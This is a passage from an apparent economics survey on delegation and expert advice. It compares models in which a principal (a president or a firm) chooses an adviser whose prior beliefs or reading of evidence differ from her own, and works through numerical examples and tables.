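The square-root rule leads to the opposite advice about delegation because the two models represent opinions differently. In Che and Kartik's model, candidates have different averages but the same variance, so they are all equally certain. With only two states, a minister whose opinion differs from the president's is also more or less certain than she is, unless his opinion is the mirror image of hers. If we gave a candidate in the continuous model the president's average but twice her variance, evidence would be worth 1.33 to him instead of 0.5. He would work harder simply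 because he was less certain, but he would also give the evidence more weight than she would like.

The theories also differ on which minister the president should choose. In Che and Kartik's model, a minister who wants half a point less is as good as one who wants half a point more, and even a president with no strong view gains from disagreement. Under the square-root rule, the minister should lean the same way as the president, and a president at even odds should choose a minister who is also at even odds. Che and Kartik note that Dur and Swank (2005) had already found something close to this second pattern in a model with two actions. In that model, a biased principal may choose a more moderate adviser because moderates value information more, while an unbiased principal wants an adviser like herself.

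Ilinov and colleagues object that the motive to persuade may depend on the adviser having only one kind of evidence to look for. If he could design his study, he might look for different evidence rather than more of it. In their own model, the best minister has no motive to persuade. He would have no reason to hide findings even if he could, because the president does what the minister wants after either finding.

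The evidence for a persuasion effect is thin. Che and Kartik report a simple regression in which majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more justices dissent. We would expect this if disagreement made justices work harder to persuade, but difficult cases may produce both long opinions and dissent.

### When advisers study more than decision-makers

Advice can induce extra learning even without any disagreement. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) considers an expert and a decision-maker who share a prior, though the expert may prefer a slightly higher decision. The best decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert learns about it by running trials, and he pays for each one. Each trial succeeds with a probability equal to the best decision. He can then tell the decision-maker anything,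 true or false.

In one of their examples, a trial costs 1/35, or 0.0286. Someone who paid for the trial and made the decision himself wouldn't run it, since it would reduce his expected loss only from 0.083 to 0.056. An adviser may still run it. The decision-maker expects him to run one trial, so she chooses 2/3 if he reports success and 1/3 if he reports failure. If he skips the trial, he can't get her to choose 1/2, the best uninformed decision, because she interprets anything he says as a report of success or failure. Even an unbiased adviser would then expect to lose 0.111, so running the trial saves him 0.056, about twice what it costs. This resembles Szalay's ban on moderate decisions, except that nobody has to impose a rule.

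The effect is stronger if the decision-maker can see how many trials the expert runs. She can then expect a certain number and ignore him if he runs fewer. If a trial costs 0.01, someone deciding for himself would run two, while an adviser facing this threat would run as many as six. The expected loss from her decision, excluding the cost of the trials, would fall from 0.042 to 0.021. The adviser would also report the results honestly, as long as he wanted a decision no more than about 0.06 higher than she did.

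Argenziano and colleagues conclude that when the bias is small enough, advice is better for the principal than delegating or doing the research herself, as long as the two don't settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. Even in the expert's favourite equilibrium, where he does no more research than he would under delegation, she gains by removing his bias from the decision. Unlike in Che and Kartik's result, the extra research doesn't depend on a conflict, and the bias only limits how much of it the expert will report.

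A decision-maker might ignore an expert who had done most of the work, even though both would be better off if she listened. To show that this is plausible, Argenziano and colleagues give the example of American courts, where expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data. A judge who finds that a witness falls short of this standard will usually exclude the testimony instead of giving it less weight.

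The president could make a similar threat if she could see which study the minister had ordered, though not what it found. Suppose she said she would cut taxes whatever he advised, unless the study was certain to reveal the truth. The minister at two-thirds would agree to learn the truth, because that would leave him with 0.710 after a learning cost of 0.290, while letting her cut taxes would give him only 0.667. An aligned minister would refuse, because certainty would leave him with 0.772 and he expects 0.8 from an uninformed cut. By demanding less than certainty, she could still push him to an accuracy of about 97.6 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under delegation. The threat works better on the minister with more doubts about the cut, so disagreement motivates him much as it does in Che and Kartik's model. But it requires her to judge the quality of his study, which the original problem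 assumes she can't do. Ilinov and colleagues acknowledge that their result on advice would change if she could observe either the study or its result.

### Stopping an expert who is still learning

A principal can also delegate but keep the right to step in. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova compare two arrangements for their expert with two sources, each able to prove one state. Under complete delegation, the expert learns for as long as he likes and then decides. Under flexible delegation, the principal watches what he learns and can stop him at any time and decide herself. The expert and the principal share a prior, but he favors one decision more than she does.

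An extra right can hurt the principal even if she never has to use it. This can happen when her preferences are close to the expert's, because the right changes what he looks for. If their preferences are far enough apart, she can only gain from having it.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, but the minister gets an extra 0.2 for cutting taxes and the president an extra 0.2 for leaving them unchanged. With a discount rate of 1, the paper's formulas give the following payoffs for the president.

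| Shared belief that a cut would help | Complete delegation | Right to stop him |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

At 0.30, the minister would go on looking for proof that a cut would help, but the president is already sure enough to leave taxes alone, so she gains by stopping him. At 0.42, both would like him to look for that proof. But the longer he finds none, the less likely it seems that a cut would help, and he knows that she will stop him sooner than he would like. He therefore looks for proof that a cut would do harm. If he finds none, his belief moves towards cutting taxes, and she doesn't want to stop him. She would rather he had looked for proof that a cut would help, but she can't tell him what to look for.

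Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova compare this right with a referendum, which lets voters take a decision away from a government that is still examining it. If the same arrangement has to cover many questions, its value depends on how often voters start out nearly convinced rather than unsure.

Delay in this model is costly to both sides, so the president sometimes wants the minister to stop learning sooner than he would choose to. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova note that if the minister also bore a large enough cost of his own while learning, he would stop before she wanted him to, and her right to stop him would make no difference. In the original delegation problem, an aligned minister always stops too soon for the president, so such a right would be worthless.

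## What the principal must know, and whose beliefs are right

A president who is 80 per cent sure that a tax cut would help should appoint a minister who is two-thirds sure. To follow this advice, she has to know what each candidate believes. The advice is also only as reliable as her own estimate, because she uses that estimate to judge how well each minister would do.

### Finding out what a candidate believes

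If experts build their reputations on public positions, as Senkov argues, the president can look up what a candidate has said.

The president would learn less from a minister's past decisions. Suppose that x is still 9, and that two former ministers have each ruled on ten proposed tax cuts, eight of which would have helped. On average, a minister who starts at 0.8 would have approved 8.75 of them, and one who starts at two-thirds would have approved 8.1. They differ more on harmful cuts, of which the first would approve 44 per cent and the second 21 per cent. But with only two harmful cuts each, the president could hardly tell whether a difference in their records came from their beliefs or from luck. It wouldn't help to ask how sure they were when they decided, because both would have been 90 per cent sure by then, and she needs to know what they believed before they studied the question.

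Even an honest statement of belief may be only approximate, because the same person can judge differently on different occasions. This is one source of the variation in expert judgement that Kahneman and colleagues surveyed in 2021. A minister who states a probability of two-thirds today might say 0.6 or 0.75 next month.

### The cost of misjudging him

Small errors of this kind hardly matter. The table shows how often a minister would be right, calculated from the president's prior of 0.8, if she thought his prior was two-thirds when she appointed him.

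| Minister's actual prior | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.863 |
| 0.6 | 0.919 |
| 0.667 | 0.923 |
| 0.7 | 0.921 |
| 0.85 | 0.869 |
| 0.9 | 0.800 |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Let k be the minister's odds divided by the best minister's odds. As long as he studies, the president loses

x/(x² − 1) × √(p(1 − p)) × (k + 1/k − 2)

compared with the best minister. In this example, the part before the last bracket is 0.045. If his odds are wrong by a factor of 1.5, she loses less than one percentage point. If they are wrong by a factor of 2, she loses 2.25 points, which is the whole advantage over an aligned minister, and a factor of 3 costs her 6 points.

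Misjudging a minister's confidence by a given factor does the same harm in either direction. For an error of a given number of percentage points, however, it is worse to appoint someone too confident. A minister who is 15 percentage points surer than he appears is right 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent for one who is 15 points less sure.

Suppose each candidate's true prior is 15 percentage points above or below the one he appears to have, with equal probability. A candidate who appears to have a prior of two-thirds would be right 89.8 per cent of the time on average. The president would do best with one who appears to be at about 0.63, but he would be right 90.1 per cent of the time, barely more than the 90 per cent she could get from an aligned minister whose opinion she knew exactly. A candidate who only appeared to share her opinion would be right 86.1 per cent of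 the time. Poor information about candidates can therefore remove nearly all the gain from choosing a less certain one, but it is no reason to look for one who seems to agree with her.

### Candidates who misstate their views

Deliberate errors are more worrying than random ones. If candidates know the square-root rule and want the job, they will all claim to be two-thirds sure. Those who are surer than that will understate their confidence in tax cuts and opponents will overstate theirs, so the president can't correct their claims by adjusting them all in the same direction.

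Candidates may not want the job, because in the model a minister gets nothing from the post itself and has to do the studying. Suppose a candidate cares only about the decision and his own effort, and shares the president's 80 per cent belief. He expects a payoff of 0.820, after his learning cost, if he does the job himself. He expects 0.9225, with no work, if the minister at two-thirds does it. By this calculation, every candidate with a belief between about 0.2 and 0.95 would rather leave the job to the minister at two-thirds, and so has no reason to lie to get it.

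The exceptions are people with extreme views. A candidate who gives the tax cut only a 5 per cent chance of helping would leave taxes alone without studying the question, and he expects to be right 95 per cent of the time. He expects the minister who puts that chance at two-thirds to be right only 80 per cent of the time. If he could pass himself off as that minister, the chance of a correct decision, by the president's own prior, would fall from 92 per cent to 20. The candidates with the strongest policy reasons to lie are therefore among the ones she most needs to avoid. A salary or the prestige of office would give the others a reason to lie too.

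Senkov answers that presidents differ too. If similar people reach very different judgements, so will the people who hire experts, and they will also face different problems. Experts of every opinion should then be in demand somewhere, so they have less reason to hide what they think. This may be true of consultants, who have many possible clients, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to be finance minister, since there is only one president to please.

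Competition need not make candidates more moderate, either. *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, by Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, studies a principal who must delegate a task to one of two biased, imperfectly informed experts, who propose actions at the same time. The experts may exaggerate their biases, partly because each considers what his rival's proposal will reveal and partly because the principal's choice between them offsets the exaggeration. She can still benefit from having a second expert, even one with the same bias as the first. These experts already have their information, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a minister who has yet to study, but it suggests that a president comparing two candidates' proposals shouldn't assume that the proposals match their opinions.

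The candidates the president wants may also not have become experts. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that people research a question because they think the research will be fruitful. If people are right on average about the value of their own work, those who go ahead will tend to be too optimistic about it. They overrate the quality of their evidence rather than the likelihood of a particular answer, so they needn't favour tax cuts. But experts are then not a random sample of opinion, whereas many of Senkov's results require a candidate for every possible prior.

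### What a minister learns from being chosen

The minister at two-thirds might also wonder why the president picked him. If he already knows that she is at 0.8 and thinks she is mistaken, as the model assumes, he learns nothing new from her choice. Suppose instead that he doesn't know her opinion but would treat it as evidence. If he knows the square-root rule, he can work out from his own odds of 2 to 1 that hers are 4 to 1. If he then adopts her view, he becomes an aligned minister, and his accuracy falls from 92.25 to 90 per cent.

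He might move only part of the way towards her opinion. If he took the geometric mean of his odds and hers, he would end up at 2.83 to 1, or a prior of 0.74, and would be right 91.7 per cent of the time. The president could anticipate this and appoint a minister at even odds, who would move to 2 to 1 once he had worked out her opinion. But the same reasoning would lead every president to appoint the minister at even odds, however sure she was. He could then learn nothing about her opinion from her choice, and would stay at even odds.

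Ilinov and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the assumption that everyone's priors are common knowledge may be too strong. They add that misstated views and what an agent infers from being chosen could both have real economic effects. Neither their paper nor Senkov's chapter works out those effects.

### When the president is wrong

So far we have counted a minister's successes using the president's prior. Suppose the president is wrong, and over many similar decisions a tax cut would help in some other proportion of cases. The next table compares three ministers when the president still believes the proportion is 80 per cent.

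| Actual chance that a cut would help | Minister at 0.667 | Aligned minister (0.8) | Minister at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.2% | 77.3% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 88.9% | 81.6% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 92.3% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 0.889 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 94.8% | 96.3% | 90% |

If the president is too sure that a cut would help, the minister whose belief is two-thirds is worth much more than she thinks. When the actual chance that a cut would help is 0.6, he is right 7.3 percentage points more often than the aligned minister, rather than the 2.25 she expects. If she isn't sure enough, he may be the worse choice, but the loss is never large. He would be right only 2.8 points less often even if a cut would always help.

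The two ministers do equally well when the actual chance is 8/9, or odds of 8 to 1. Any two ministers who study do equally well when the true odds equal the product of their own odds, here 2 × 4. Below that point, the less confident one does better. The president's best minister therefore beats an aligned one when the true odds are below the president's own odds raised to the power 1.5. This holds if the president is right, overconfident, or only somewhat underconfident.

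Any observer who gives the tax cut less than an 8/9 chance of helping would prefer the minister who gives it a two-thirds chance to the aligned candidate, and so would the aligned candidate himself. An observer who gives it a 0.95 chance would object to appointing that minister.

Given her own beliefs, the president has no extra reason to choose a less certain minister as insurance against her own mistakes. A minister's accuracy changes linearly with the true chance, so only her average estimate of that chance matters. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95, her prior is 0.8 and her best minister is still one who puts it at two-thirds. If she has good reason to think 0.8 is too high, she should lower it and then apply the rule to the lower figure.

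The insurance is worth more to other people, such as voters who suspect that leaders are generally too sure of their opinions. Some evidence supports this suspicion. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) cites studies that found overconfidence among chief executives, managers, investors, lawyers and doctors. But overconfidence can take several forms, and a leader who overrates her own abilities doesn't necessarily hold too extreme an opinion about taxes.

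### Natural selection as the principal

Senkov's evolutionary account of probability weighting, the overrating of small probabilities and underrating of large ones, treats natural selection as the principal. This principal's "prior" cannot be wrong because it is how often things actually happen, so selection would favour people who put the odds at the square root of the true odds.

Taken literally, this account predicts that the distortion of an outcome's probability depends on how many alternatives there are and how likely each one is, which seems not to fit a single weighting curve. Suppose one outcome has a 64 per cent chance (9 in 14). If only one other outcome is possible, the square-root rule turns this into 57 per cent. If the remainder is split into chances of 4 in 14 and 1 in 14, as in the choice between two taxes and no cut, the rule turns the same 64 per cent into 50 per cent.

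Steiner and Stewart (2016), in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, explain the same pattern without any incentive to investigate. In their theory, people perceive their options with some noise, which leads to something like the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. Suppose two gambles are each worth 10, and a person sees each as worth 12 or 8 with equal chances. Each impression is right on average, but he picks the gamble that looks better, and three times in four that gamble looks worth 12. On average, he thinks his choice is worth 11.

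Unbiased perception therefore makes people overvalue whatever they choose. Steiner and Stewart find that the best way of perceiving the options corrects for this, partly by overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones.

This explanation works for gambles with stated odds, which Senkov's account is hard to apply to. The two theories also differ on when the distortion should disappear. Without noise there is no winner's curse, so Steiner and Stewart's bias has nothing to correct. Under the square-root rule, the best distortion stays the same however easy it is to learn, though it matters less as learning gets easier. An experiment that made options easier to perceive without changing their probabilities might help distinguish between the theories.

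### Choosing how someone reads evidence

A minister with a different prior starts from different odds but reads the evidence correctly. In Espitia's model, a firm can choose an employee who disagrees with it only about how strongly a signal points to a state. They agree on how likely each state is at the start and how often each signal appears. The employee gets private information at no cost, then makes a decision on which his interests differ from the firm's.

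An overconfident employee exaggerates this link. He thinks high signals are stronger evidence of high states, and low signals of low states, than they really are. For any pair of cut-offs, one for the state and one for the signal, he assigns at least the true probability to both falling at or below their cut-offs. Espitia uses this definition because it works for any number of states and signals.

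In one of the paper's cases, a chief executive picks a manager to set a subordinate's reward and worries that the manager will be too soft. Suppose that good and bad performance are equally likely. The chief executive wants a reward of 10 for good performance and 0 for bad, while the manager wants 10 for good and 4 for bad. The manager sees a signal of performance that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual reward and the one they want.

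| Who decides | Reward after a bad sign | Reward after a good sign | Chief executive's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, if she could see the sign | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Manager who reads the sign correctly | 5.2 | 8.8 | 21.44 |
| Manager who takes the sign as proof | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Chief executive without the sign | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The chief executive prefers the manager who wrongly takes the sign as proof. Espitia explains why by splitting the firm's loss into three parts:

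uncertainty left after the signal + (average bias)² + variance of the bias across signals.

For the manager who reads the sign correctly, these are 16, 4 and 1.44. He gives 3.2 too much after a bad sign and 0.8 too much after a good one. The average excess is 2 for both managers, because both agree with the firm about how common good performance is and how often each sign appears. Their beliefs can change only how that excess is divided between the two signs, and the overconfident manager gives 2 too much after each.

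Overconfidence helps here because the manager adjusts too little to what he sees. If an employee adjusts too much, the firm wants an underconfident one. An employee who reads the evidence correctly is best for the firm if and only if the expected gap between what the two want is the same after every signal. With more than two states or signals, Espitia proves the results on over- and underconfidence only when this gap doesn't vary too much.

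Another weakness in the case for underconfidence is that an underconfident employee makes little use of his information, so the firm may do better to decide without it and avoid his bias. Take Espitia's example of a nuclear plant whose risk manager sees little need for precautions when the risk is low. Suppose that the director wants precautions of 4 at low risk and 10 at high risk, the manager wants 0 and 10, and the other numbers are as before. The best manager for the director would treat a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time as if it were right only 68 per cent of the time. Her loss would then be 9.76, compared with 11.2 if he read the sign correctly. But she would lose only 9 if she ignored the sign and set precautions at 7 herself.

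If the firm can also pay for particular decisions, payments and beliefs serve different purposes, and choosing a manager with the right beliefs leads to a flatter pay scheme. In the example of the soft manager, the best contract halves the overconfident manager's average bias and pays him 1, in the same units as the losses, whichever of the two agreed rewards he gives. A manager who reads the sign correctly would get 2.56 for the lower reward and 0.16 for the higher one.

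The president's case for a less certain minister does not carry over to this model, because the employee already has his information and needs no encouragement to get it. If he and the firm want the same thing, Espitia's result implies that any misreading that changes what he does can only hurt the firm. The two kinds of bias also lead to different errors. With the same 80 per cent sign, a manager whose prior for good performance was 0.6 rather than 0.5 would be too optimistic after either sign, whereas an overconfident manager is too optimistic after a good sign and too pessimistic after a bad one.

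Espitia's model therefore predicts that people in sales or marketing are likely to be more confident than people in auditing or compliance, but the paper doesn't test this. Like Senkov, Espitia assumes that the firm can observe the beliefs of a varied pool of candidates, and that candidates infer nothing from being hired. To support the assumption that beliefs are observable, the paper cites evidence that firms learn quickly about their employees. This evidence is more relevant to a firm promoting its own staff than to a president, who has to judge ministers before they start work.
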